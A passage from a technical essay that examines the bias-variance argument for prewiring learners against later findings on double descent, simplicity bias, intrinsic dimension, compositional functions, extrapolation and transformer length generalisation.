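| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 98 | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1.01 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

Variance is as low with 1,000 features as with 10, but the learner with 1,000 features has learned very little. Its error is close to that of always predicting zero.

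In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues worked out when the extra parameters help. If all features are equally strong and unrelated, as in the table, the best model has fewer features than examples. A small penalty on large weights, tuned to the data, also beats an exact fit.

The result is different if the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables that determine the output. Each new feature then adds information about those variables. For natural settings of this model, the error keeps falling beyond the threshold and is lowest with unlimited features, even though the learner fits its examples exactly. The learner uses the same rule in both cases, but the rule's bias toward small weights suits only this one.

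Under some conditions, the weights of a very wide neural network barely move during training, and the network behaves like a linear model with a huge number of random features. This special case does not cover networks that learn new features from the data.

### A soft preference for simple functions

The usual explanation for large networks has the same form as the one for regression. The network can represent almost any function, and its training favours simple ones among those that fit. Wilson illustrates this soft inductive bias with a high-degree polynomial that has a penalty on each coefficient, which grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner finds the line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, it can still use the higher powers to fit them. In Wilson's experiments on three curves, a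 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every training set size.

Wilson backs the explanation with an old theorem. The consistency proof in the 1992 paper needed one margin ε that covered every function in the class, so a class rich enough to fit anything made the margin useless. The theorem instead gives each function its own margin. Before seeing any data, the analyst assigns each function f a weight P(f), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

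R(f) ≤ T(f) + √[(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where R and T are again the true error and the training error. Suppose P(f) is 2 to the power −K for a function that takes K bits to write down. With 50,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, a function of 1,000 bits has a margin of about 0.08. A function of 200,000 bits has a margin above 1, which guarantees nothing. The size of the class does not appear in the formula. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10.

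It is less clear why large networks should favour simple functions. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up a growing share of all possible weight settings as a network gets larger. In one experiment Wilson cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting that fitted the data, and the resulting networks were competitive with normally trained ones. This suggests that much of the bias towards simple functions comes from the architecture, and that gradient descent is not essential to it.

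Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this explanation leaves a gap. Classical theorems guarantee that a learner restricted to a small class of functions will do about as well on new data as on its training data, whatever the task. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual function. How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it. Bounds like the one above are tight only if functions that fit the data have large weights, which is an assumption about the task. So "simple" may just be a name for whatever functions the network tends to learn, which would leave unexplained why those functions do well on new data.

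Damien Teney and colleagues give a reason to take the objection seriously in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). They argue that the simplicity bias does not help with every task. Standard networks have a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but a poor one for tabular data.

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested whether the peak comes from the flexible class itself or from choosing one function out of it. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with either 20 percent or all of the training labels randomized. They compared these networks with an approximate Bayesian average, which combines the predictions of many networks in proportion to each network's probability given the data and a prior preference for small weights.

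The single networks had a sharp peak in error, but the average had no pronounced peak. With all labels random, the loss at one width near the peak was 8.659 for single networks and 2.303 for the average. The second number is ln 10, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability, which is the best possible prediction when the labels are random. The single networks typically gave the recorded label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. Variance can therefore add a huge amount of error or almost none for the same architecture, depending on what the learner does with the functions that fit the data. Cheng and Spiegel note that double descent is still not well understood in full generality.

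### What is left of the premise

Taken literally, the first premise is still true: a learner with no preference among the functions that fit its data will have high variance. The mistake was to treat a network's size as a measure of how weak its biases are. A wide network can represent almost any function, but its architecture and training still favour some functions over others, so high capacity does not necessarily lead to high variance.

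A flexible learner can still need many examples if its preference does not suit the task. Suppose the output depends on only 10 of 1,000 equally strong features. The preference for small weights does not favor those ten, and by the formula above, the learner needs about 11,000 examples to reduce the sum of squared bias and variance to 0.1. If a designer who knows which ten features matter removes the others, the learner needs about 111.

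A learner with a general preference for using few features would also need far fewer than 11,000 examples, and it could find the right ten features from the data. The designer therefore does not have to know the ten features or prewire them, so the example supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

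## How many examples it takes to cover an input space

If a learner's built-in biases do not single out the right function, the training examples have to do so. The second premise of the prewiring argument is that nobody can collect enough examples for this when inputs have many dimensions. A simple count makes this look plausible. A black-and-white picture of 16 × 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ forms, or about 10⁷⁷. The training sets in the 1992 digit experiments held 200 pictures, and even a billion examples would include only about one form in 10⁶⁸.

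A large input space does not by itself mean that a learner needs many examples. Suppose the learner knows that the output is the colour of one of the 256 pixels, but not which one. Each random picture rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so fifteen pictures almost always identify the right pixel, and the learner is then correct on all 10⁷⁷ possible pictures. The number of examples needed depends on how many functions are still possible, so a general argument about hard tasks has to assume something about that number.

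### The best rate for the worst function

Geman and colleagues linked the problem to what Richard Bellman had called the "curse of dimensionality" in 1961. Statisticians usually study it under the mild assumption that the target is smooth. The more derivatives the target has, a number written s, the less abruptly it can change.

A rough calculation shows what smoothness is worth. Suppose the inputs fill a cube in d dimensions evenly, and the learner divides the cube into cells of width h and predicts the average output in each cell. If the target has a limited slope, it varies by about h within a cell, so the squared bias is about h². Each cell contains about n·h^d of the n examples, so the variance is about 1/(n·h^d). The sum is smallest when the two terms are about equal, which happens at h = n^(−1/(2+d)) and gives an error of about n^(−2/(2+d)). For a target with s derivatives, the learner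 can fit a polynomial in each cell, which lowers the squared bias to about h^(2s). The squared error then shrinks as

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this is the best possible rate. To cut the error tenfold, a learner needs 10^(1 + d/2s) times as much data:

| Input dimensions (d) | More data needed, s = 1 | More data needed, s = 10 |
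|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 30 times | about 11 times |
| 8 | 10⁵ times | about 25 times |
| 26 | 10¹⁴ times | about 200 times |
| 256 | 10¹²⁹ times | about 6 × 10¹³ times |

Statisticians call this a minimax rate. A learning method's worst-case error is its error on the target in the class where it does worst, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method achieves. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, called such a rate uniform because it has to hold for the whole class of functions.

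The targets that make the rate so slow are very odd. Each one divides the cube into small cells and has a little bump in each cell that points up or down at random. Examples from one cell carry no information about the bump in any other, so the learner needs examples from every cell. Even with only two cells per side, a 256-dimensional cube has 2²⁵⁶ cells. Reading is probably not like this, because what a person learns about an E in one corner of the page also holds in the others.

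The bound also assumes that inputs occur everywhere in the cube. A similar theorem in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) states this assumption explicitly, requiring the probability density of the inputs to stay above some positive constant throughout. So the bound may not apply to a real task if its inputs occupy only a small part of the space, or if its target has more structure than smoothness.

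### No free lunch

If we assume nothing about a task, not even smoothness, examples carry no information about unseen inputs. David Wolpert proved a well-known theorem to this effect in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* as the result that every learner gets 50 percent of unseen examples right, averaged over all yes/no problems. The earlier task with three yes/no answers is a small example, since the remaining functions split evenly on every missing input. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a textbook version without the average, in which every learner has some task on which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly.

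Tom Mitchell had made much the same case in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He considered a program that keeps every generalisation consistent with the examples it has seen. If the program starts with all conceivable generalisations, then for any new input, half of the remaining ones include it and half exclude it, however many examples the program has seen, so it can only label inputs that were in its training set.

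The no-free-lunch theorems and Mitchell's argument support only the weak claim, that a learner needs some preference, though people often cite the theorems as a reason to tailor a learner to each problem. In Wolpert's average, elastic matching and convolutional networks also score 50 percent, because a designer's knowledge of handwriting would not help if every labelling of pictures were equally likely. The strong claim, that each problem needs its own learner, also requires that the tasks people care about be too different for any single preference to suit them. The textbook version does not establish this either, because one learner could do well on every task that ever comes up and fail only on tasks that never do. Mitchell's list of legitimate sources of bias included knowledge of the domain, but also a preference for simplicity and analogy with earlier learning, neither of which is specific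 to a particular task.

### A preference that suits many tasks

Goldblum and colleagues argue that most real tasks share a structure that neural networks already favour. They measure this structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. Few strings can be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. Of all the ways to label 1,000 pictures yes or no, fewer than one in 10²⁹ has a description of 900 bits or less, so Wolpert's average consists almost entirely of labellings with no pattern.

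Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of tabular and image datasets, and most sets of labels shrank to well below the size that random labels would need. Hardly anyone thinks that real labels are random, so another of their experiments is more informative. They took tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network were wrong. The network still predicted well, and an error bound based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its performance.

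The preference also appeared in untrained networks. GPT-2, a language model, produced short repetitive sequences of two symbols far more often than irregular ones when its weights were still random.

Goldblum and colleagues also question whether people need to match the learner to the task by hand. Suppose a designer has 100 million candidate models and picks the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. With 99 percent probability, its error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and an architecture takes few bits to specify, so a modest amount of data is enough to choose one. Somebody still has to write a list that includes a good candidate, but that is much easier than working out the right bias for each problem in advance.

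The results of Teney and colleagues on tabular data are one limit to this case. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge another, that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per input and so cannot carry out some procedures that take only a few lines of code. Their experiments also don't show how many examples a simplicity preference saves on a task like vision, which depends on the structure of real tasks.

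### Pictures occupy little of the space

Pixels chosen at random look like static and practically never form a picture of anything. Photographs of a cup on a turntable under fixed lighting may each have millions of pixels, but a single number, the angle of the turntable, determines every pixel, so the photographs lie along a closed curve in the space of possible images. The intrinsic dimension of a set of data is the number of such quantities needed to specify one item.

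Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of several standard image sets in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their method relies on how quickly the number of neighbouring images grows with distance. In m dimensions, doubling the radius around an image multiplies the number of other images within it by about 2^m.

| Image set | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
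|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

Each estimate is a range because the result depends on how many neighbours the method uses. The method also assumes that the pictures lie near a smooth surface, which Pope and colleagues could not confirm for real photographs. They did check the method on pictures of dogs that a network generated from ten freely varying numbers, and the estimate was around ten.

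Pope and colleagues then trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures. As the free numbers used to generate each picture increased from 16 to 128, the networks needed more examples to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little or no difference. Real image sets showed roughly the same relation between free numbers and examples needed, with some exceptions when the training sets were small.

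The intrinsic dimension replaces d in the calculation with cells, since only the cells that contain data matter. Nearest neighbours benefits from this even if its designer doesn't know the shape of the surface, because it averages over whatever examples lie close to the new input. This undermines the 1992 argument's inference that a large number of pixels requires an impossible number of examples.

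On this account, low intrinsic dimension is not enough to make learning from photographs feasible, and the target must also be extremely smooth or have some other helpful structure. Even with 26 dimensions, the lowest estimate for ImageNet, a target with one derivative needs 10¹⁴ times as much data for a tenfold cut in error. For MNIST at the high estimate of 13, the factor is about 30 million. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a learner may find it hard to map pixels to positions on the surface, because real data often lack the regular shapes that theorists assume.

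### Functions made of small parts

The other escape is for the target to consist of simple pieces. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, use a function of eight inputs as their example:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

Suppose a function of eight variables is a tree of seven parts, each taking two inputs. A network with the same tree structure can approximate each part separately. Approximating a two-input function with one derivative to within ε takes about ε^(−2) units. If no part magnifies errors much, the whole tree is then accurate to within a constant times ε. With ε = 0.1, this comes to about 7 × 100 = 700 units, leaving out constants. A network with one hidden layer cannot use the tree structure, so the general bound for functions of eight variables applies, which is about 10⁸ units. With 256 inputs, the tree-structured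 network needs about 25,500 units, while the general bound is about 10²⁵⁶.

These figures count units, but the same thing happens with examples. Schmidt-Hieber proved that when a target is a composition of parts, the exponent in the best possible rate depends on the number of inputs to each part. For the tree, with one derivative per part, the squared error shrinks as

n^(−2/(2+2)) = n^(−1/2)

apart from logarithmic factors. A tenfold cut in error takes about 100 times as much data, whether the tree has eight inputs or 256. Stone's rate, for a target with no structure beyond smoothness, would require 10⁵ times as much data in the first case and 10¹²⁹ in the second.

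The theorem gives the rate at which the error falls, but its constants depend on the number of parts, and Schmidt-Hieber notes that they may be large enough to spoil the result for small samples. Roughness also accumulates from level to level. On a scale where a function with one derivative has smoothness 1, a chain of three parts with smoothness 1/2 each has smoothness 1/8.

A designer does not have to know the tree, because Schmidt-Hieber's learner searches all networks with a limited number of non-zero weights, and the data determine which connections to keep. The same paper compares deep networks with wavelets, an older nonparametric method that adds up small waves at fixed positions and scales. For targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), with one derivative, wavelet methods can do no better than Stone's rate in d dimensions, whereas deep networks achieve the rate for a single dimension.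 On these targets, then, deep networks do better than at least one of the older flexible methods with which Geman and colleagues had classed neural networks, provided that training finds a network whose error on the examples is close to the lowest possible.

Schmidt-Hieber's networks may have a huge number of weights, but most of them must be zero, which is not how people usually train networks. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. It limits the overall size of the weights, measured by multiplying together a size for each layer, but not their number. The number of examples needed again grows exponentially with the number of inputs to each part of the function, not with the total number of inputs.

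Depth does not help with every target function. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes that deep networks match Stone's rate for smooth functions, but that they are "not immune to the curse of dimensionality" without further assumptions.

### How common such functions are

Danhofer and colleagues argue that practically every task worth learning is a composition of small parts. They prove that any function a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time (technically, a time that grows as a power of the input's length) has this form. The proof represents the computer's work as a circuit with a manageable number of logic gates, each taking only a few inputs. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests a more physical reason why natural tasks have this form, which is that the processes that generate the data may be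 built up through local interactions, from one scale to the next.

The theorem on circuits is too general to explain by itself why learning works, but it changes where the difficulty lies. Suppose a circuit of 1,000 two-input gates correctly classifies 16 × 16 black-and-white pictures. Describing the circuit takes about 25,000 bits, since each gate needs about 25 bits to specify its two inputs and its type. By the description-length bound, about 850,000 examples are then enough to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that any such circuit that fits them all has an error below 10 percent. That is a large training set, but far smaller than the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible pictures.

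The learner still has to find such a circuit. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved in 1986 that no efficient method can do this for all circuits of moderate size if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers rely on the assumption that they exist. So for some targets, the examples contain enough information, but no practical learner can extract it. Geman and colleagues had attributed the limit to the number of examples, but for functions with short descriptions, the limit can be computation instead.

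*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) writes the target as a series of basic operations and converts that series into a network, with guarantees on the network's depth and width. This avoids assuming the worst about each part, so it can lead to smaller networks for realistic tasks.

### Depth as a built-in bias

A designer chooses the number of layers before training, so depth fits the definition of prewiring. But depth builds in only the expectation that the target consists of parts, without specifying the parts or how they fit together. The same expectation applies to handwriting, speech and translation. Under Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, a designer can choose a depth knowing only upper limits on the number of inputs to each part and on the parts' smoothness. Geman and colleagues recommended something much more specific, designing a bias "for each particular problem".

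But the theorem assumes that training finds a near-optimal network, and depth may not be enough for that. When Poggio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a five-layer fully connected network did clearly worse than five-layer networks whose units each saw only a small patch of the image. Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question whether gradient descent can discover the parts of a function without such help.

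The number of examples needed seems to depend on whether the target can be learned in easy steps. Suppose every input is +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product x₁x₂x₃ of three inputs hidden among many. No single input or pair of inputs is correlated with the output, so gradient descent has little to guide it at the start. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is easier, even though it contains the same product, because the network can learn x₁ alone and then use each term to learn the next. Theorists call such targets staircase functions and have proved that gradient descent can learn them efficiently on suitable networks.

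Danhofer and colleagues note that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if the training data include examples for each of its parts. Written text often contains the intermediate steps of a calculation or argument, which they suggest may help explain how language models learn to reason.

Even when a compositional solution exists, training may not find it if the network has the wrong shape. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) describes a narrow range of depth and connectivity in which training finds such a solution. A designer who relies on depth as a general-purpose bias still has to find that range, either from knowledge of the task or by trial and error.

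## Interpolation, extrapolation and rules that reach beyond the data

The theorems about depth assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. The third premise of the prewiring argument is that hard perceptual tasks require extrapolation, which general-purpose learners do badly. Whether this is right depends on what extrapolation means, and people use the word for three different situations:

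- The new input lies outside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every example.
- The new input is far from every training example.
- The new input is beyond the range of sizes or lengths in the training set, like a sum with more digits than any the learner has seen.

Whether a point lies inside the hull of the examples does not determine whether it is close to one of them. If the examples form a ring, a point in the middle is inside their hull but may be far from all of them, while a point just beyond the ring is close to an example even though it lies outside the hull.

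### Outside the convex hull

If each input is a single number, the convex hull of a training set is the interval from its smallest value to its largest. A new value from the same source falls outside only if it sets a record, and after 100 examples the chance of that is 2 in 101. In general, a point x lies in the hull of the examples x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N·x_N, where no λ is negative and they add up to 1

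An input with many dimensions lies outside the convex hull of the training data if its value along even one direction, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers, is higher than that of every training example.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new inputs with more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall in the convex hull of the training examples. They relied on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about N examples spread evenly at random through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that another random point from the ball lands in the examples' hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. This threshold is about 50 examples for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50 and 10¹³ for 100, though these figures are rough because the theorem describes the limit of very large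 d.

Low intrinsic dimension, which makes learning from pictures easier, does not help keep new points inside the hull. Take 1,000 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Any new point on the circle is within about 0.003 of an example, yet it is outside the hull, because the hull is a polygon whose sides cut inside the circle. Balestriero and colleagues simulated points on a single curve that wound through more and more dimensions. The number of examples needed to keep a constant share of new points inside the hull still rose exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the whole curve.

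For real pictures, they took either the central patch of each image or a blurred and shrunken copy, and counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images. The share dropped exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, and became negligible long before that number reached the size of the full image. The largest patches had 147 values, 19 percent of an MNIST digit and less than 1 percent of an ImageNet photograph. An image in the hull stays there when pixels are left out, so the share for whole images can be no larger than the share for patches.

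Balestriero and colleagues also checked the representation inside a trained network. ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers that had trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and measured the share of test images in the hull:

| Image set | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
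| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They concluded that current models extrapolate almost all the time. They added that, because some of these models outperform people, whether an input lies outside the convex hull of the training data is a poor predictor of how well a model will do.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but objected to the choice of coordinates. If we describe the photographs of a cup on a turntable by their angles, the one at 45 degrees lies between those at 40 and 50 degrees, even though it lies outside their convex hull in pixel space.

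Bonnasse-Gahot looked for better coordinates by training fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. An autoencoder, a second network that reduces its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it, compressed the activity of those units. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to classify images as accurately as the original network. In this compressed space, nearly all test images fell in the hull of the training images, compared with about half when the activity was compressed to 16 numbers.

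So the same test image can be inside or outside the hull, depending on how we describe it. The 1992 conclusion does not follow either way. If we use pixels, every learner extrapolates, including those that read digits almost perfectly, so extrapolation in this sense does not prevent learning. If we use the compressed coordinates, the networks hardly extrapolate.

### Far from every example

Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether being in the hull predicts a correct answer. The 16-number space allowed a fair comparison because about half of the test images lay inside the hull and half outside. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor than being in the hull. An image outside the hull but close to a training image usually got the right label, and errors became more common as the distance grew, even inside the hull. In the 128-unit layer, the link between distance and errors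 was stronger in the better networks.

Part of this link follows from how the network is built. It computes its answer directly from the last hidden layer, so images with similar activity there nearly always get the same label. The finding is still relevant to the 1992 argument, because distance in that layer is very different from distance in pixels. Geman and colleagues had designed the elastic distance by hand to bring handwritten digits close to other examples of the same digit. Bonnasse-Gahot's networks learned a representation with a similar effect from labelled images. It is less clear how much their architecture contributed. The fully connected networks did poorly on CIFAR-10 and did not follow the pattern on every measure of distance.

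Distance from the data also matters less when a learner's rule does not depend on it, as with the earlier learner that only had to find the right pixel. Any new random picture differs from each of its fifteen examples in roughly half the pixels, but the learner still gets it right. A learner's behavior far from its data depends on how its rule continues there, which is known quite precisely for the most common kind of neural network.

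### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden layer of m such units computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m·max(0, w_m·x + b_m)

Along a ray from the origin in a fixed direction v, x = tv with t ≥ 0, and the input to unit i is t(wᵢ·v) + bᵢ. This input changes sign at most once as t grows. After the last of these changes, no unit switches on or off, so f is a straight line in t. Its slope is the sum of aᵢ(wᵢ·v) over the units with wᵢ·v > 0.

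This shows that the network must eventually become linear, but the last change of sign could be very far out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that networks become linear almost as soon as the data end. They trained networks of various depths and widths on curved targets and fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in every case. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the difference between the slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

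Extrapolating along a straight line can fail badly on a periodic target. Suppose a ReLU network has learned sin(x) perfectly over several periods. Beyond the data, it continues along a straight line. If the line slopes, the error grows without limit. If it is flat at height c, the average squared error is ½ + c², so the best possible result is ½, the same as always predicting 0 without having seen any data. A ReLU network would likewise continue the boundary in the 1992 sine wave task as a straight line.

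Xu and colleagues' networks also failed beyond the training range on quadratic and square-root targets. They succeeded on linear targets only if the training inputs extended in every direction from the origin. They failed when one input had been constant during training, or always positive. Xu and colleagues connect this to a familiar failure in image recognition, where some combinations of features are missing from the training set, for example because every camel in it stands in a desert.

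Networks of tanh units instead tend to a constant far from the data, because each unit levels off at −1 or 1. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proved this, according to *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (2024). The 2020 paper also proposed a remedy, the "Snake" unit, which adds the square of a sine wave to its input. A network of Snake units learned sin(x) and continued it beyond the data at the right frequency, with a slightly wrong amplitude. With enough units, such a network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function.

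Snake proved less reliable in later tests. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that training often pushed the frequency of Snake networks as high as it would go and missed the correct one. When the frequency was adjustable, the networks could not even learn the Snake function itself. Periodicity was built in, but training still had to find the period, and gradient descent is poor at this.

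### Leaving only straight lines to learn

If a network continues in straight lines, a designer can arrange for it to need nothing else. Xu and colleagues tried this on graph neural networks, whose inputs are points joined by edges. Each point repeatedly collects messages from its neighbours, and a small ReLU network processes them. One task was to find the shortest path to each point. A standard algorithm, Bellman–Ford, updates the shortest known distance d to point u at step k by

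d_k(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + length of the edge from v to u]

In the usual architecture, each point adds up its incoming messages, so the small networks have to learn something equivalent to taking a minimum. That function is not linear, and the networks make errors on inputs outside the range of their training data. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the small networks only have to learn to add two numbers. Such networks found shortest paths in larger graphs and with edge lengths they had not seen. Building in a maximum likewise let networks extrapolate when finding the largest number of edges at any point.

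Designers can also build a bias into the input data. In another experiment, networks had to predict how bodies move under gravity. They failed on unfamiliar masses and distances when the input listed each body's mass, position and velocity. They did much better when the designers added, for each pair of bodies, one body's mass times the displacement between the two, divided by the cube of the distance. The network could have computed this quantity from the other inputs, but supplying it left only linear steps to learn.

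These experiments are some of the best evidence for the strong claim. Xu and colleagues conclude that extrapolation beyond the training range relies on building in non-linear operations specific to the task, which takes expert knowledge or an extensive search through models. Choosing the candidate that does best on held-out examples works well when those examples resemble the inputs the network will meet. But in these experiments the built-in operation made much less difference within the training range, so held-out examples from that range would hardly help in choosing a candidate, and the designer needs some examples from beyond it. Xu and colleagues also mention an alternative to design, which is to train first on unlabelled data from the wider range so that the network learns a suitable representation.

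Sometimes a much less specific bias is enough. *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (Phua, 2026) studies a network that infers a logical rule from examples and was trained on problems with 6 to 12 yes/no variables. It agreed with 77 percent of the labels it had received on problems with 128 variables, and with only 61 percent on problems with 256. Its output depended partly on the order of the variables. After Phua removed this dependence from the architecture, accuracy at 128 variables rose to 88 percent. The change relies only on the fact that the names and order of the variables are arbitrary, so it requires no knowledge of any particular rule.

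### Short strings and long strings

A child who has learned to add short numbers can add long ones. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether networks generalise to longer inputs in this way. They trained 20,910 networks on fifteen tasks with strings of 1 to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The training program kept generating new strings, so the networks did not run out of examples.

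The tasks differ in how much memory they require, which is how the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked formal languages in 1956. For parity, a learner only needs to remember whether it has seen an even or odd number of 1s so far. Reversing a string requires a stack, a pile of symbols in which only the top one is accessible. Duplicating a string requires a tape that the learner can move along and read anywhere.

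Delétang and colleagues compared five architectures: a recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a Stack-RNN, a Tape-RNN and a transformer. An RNN reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, with the same weights at every step. An LSTM is an RNN with extra components for preserving information. The Stack-RNN and Tape-RNN are RNNs that can use a stack and a tape, respectively. The table gives the percentage of correct symbols on the longer strings for the best run of each architecture. Guessing scores 50 percent on every task except sorting, where it scores 20.

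| Task | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicate a string | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| Sort symbols | 28 | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 59 |

Delétang and colleagues counted a task as solved at 90 percent or more. By this standard, the RNN solved four of the fifteen tasks, the LSTM five, the transformer two, the Stack-RNN seven and the Tape-RNN eleven.

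How these networks work explains much of the pattern. An RNN solves parity at any length because each step depends only on the current symbol and a state that takes a few values, all of which occur in short strings. It cannot reverse long strings because its fixed-size state cannot store them. A Stack-RNN learns to push the symbols onto a stack and then pop them off, and this procedure is the same for 500 symbols as for five.

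More training data did not help the architectures that failed, even when they fitted the short strings perfectly. Geman and colleagues had blamed a shortage of examples, but here examples were unlimited and the problem was that none were long. Delétang and colleagues note that suitable weights may exist even though their training did not find them.

### Position codes

Transformers failed on most of these tasks. Delétang and colleagues suspect the cause is the codes that tell a transformer each symbol's position, which attention by itself ignores. The transformer solved sorting, where the order of the input doesn't matter. Order doesn't matter in parity either, but the transformer failed there even without a position code, so the codes can't be the whole explanation. With the simplest kind of code, the network learns a separate list of numbers for every position. If no training string is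 longer than 40 symbols, training never sets the numbers for position 41. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes such codes as undefined beyond the training length.

Relative codes instead represent the distance between two symbols. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares relative and absolute codes on a task in which each output is the symbol three places earlier. The transformers were trained on strings of up to 16 symbols. At length 48, the one with a rotary code, a widely used relative code, was still 100 percent accurate, while the one with learned absolute positions scored 37 percent. The absolute-position model was still correct on the first 16 positions, a third of the string, but performed at about chance on the rest.

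The distance in this task is always three, so no new values arise with a relative code. In reversal, by contrast, the kth answer comes 2k − 1 places after the symbol it repeats, so strings longer than 40 symbols involve distances above 79, which never occurred in training. Delétang and colleagues tried five options for encoding position, including rotary codes and no code at all, and their transformers failed to reverse long strings with any of them. They found that activity in a transformer's first layer looked much the same at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150.

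One way around this is to give short training strings the kinds of position values that long strings would have. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, did this by drawing the values at random from a continuous range. The method improved results at unseen lengths and can be combined with several existing position codes. Another way is to add a component that, like a recurrent network, updates a state as it reads. *Rational Transductors* (2026) describes a transformer of this kind. After training on strings of 40 symbols, it was 99 percent accurate on strings of 1,000, where transformers with standard position codes performed at chance.

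Theory gives only limited assurance that ordinary transformers will generalise to longer inputs. A length generalisation bound is a length L such that a network that is right on all inputs up to L is also right on all longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) discusses proofs that such bounds exist if the network's internal functions cannot change too abruptly, and notes that these proofs appear to conflict with its own theorem. The likely reason is that its theorem uses components whose output can jump, such as rounding. Even where bounds exist, they can grow exponentially with the properties of the network, so the training inputs may need to be impractically long.

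### A memory without positions

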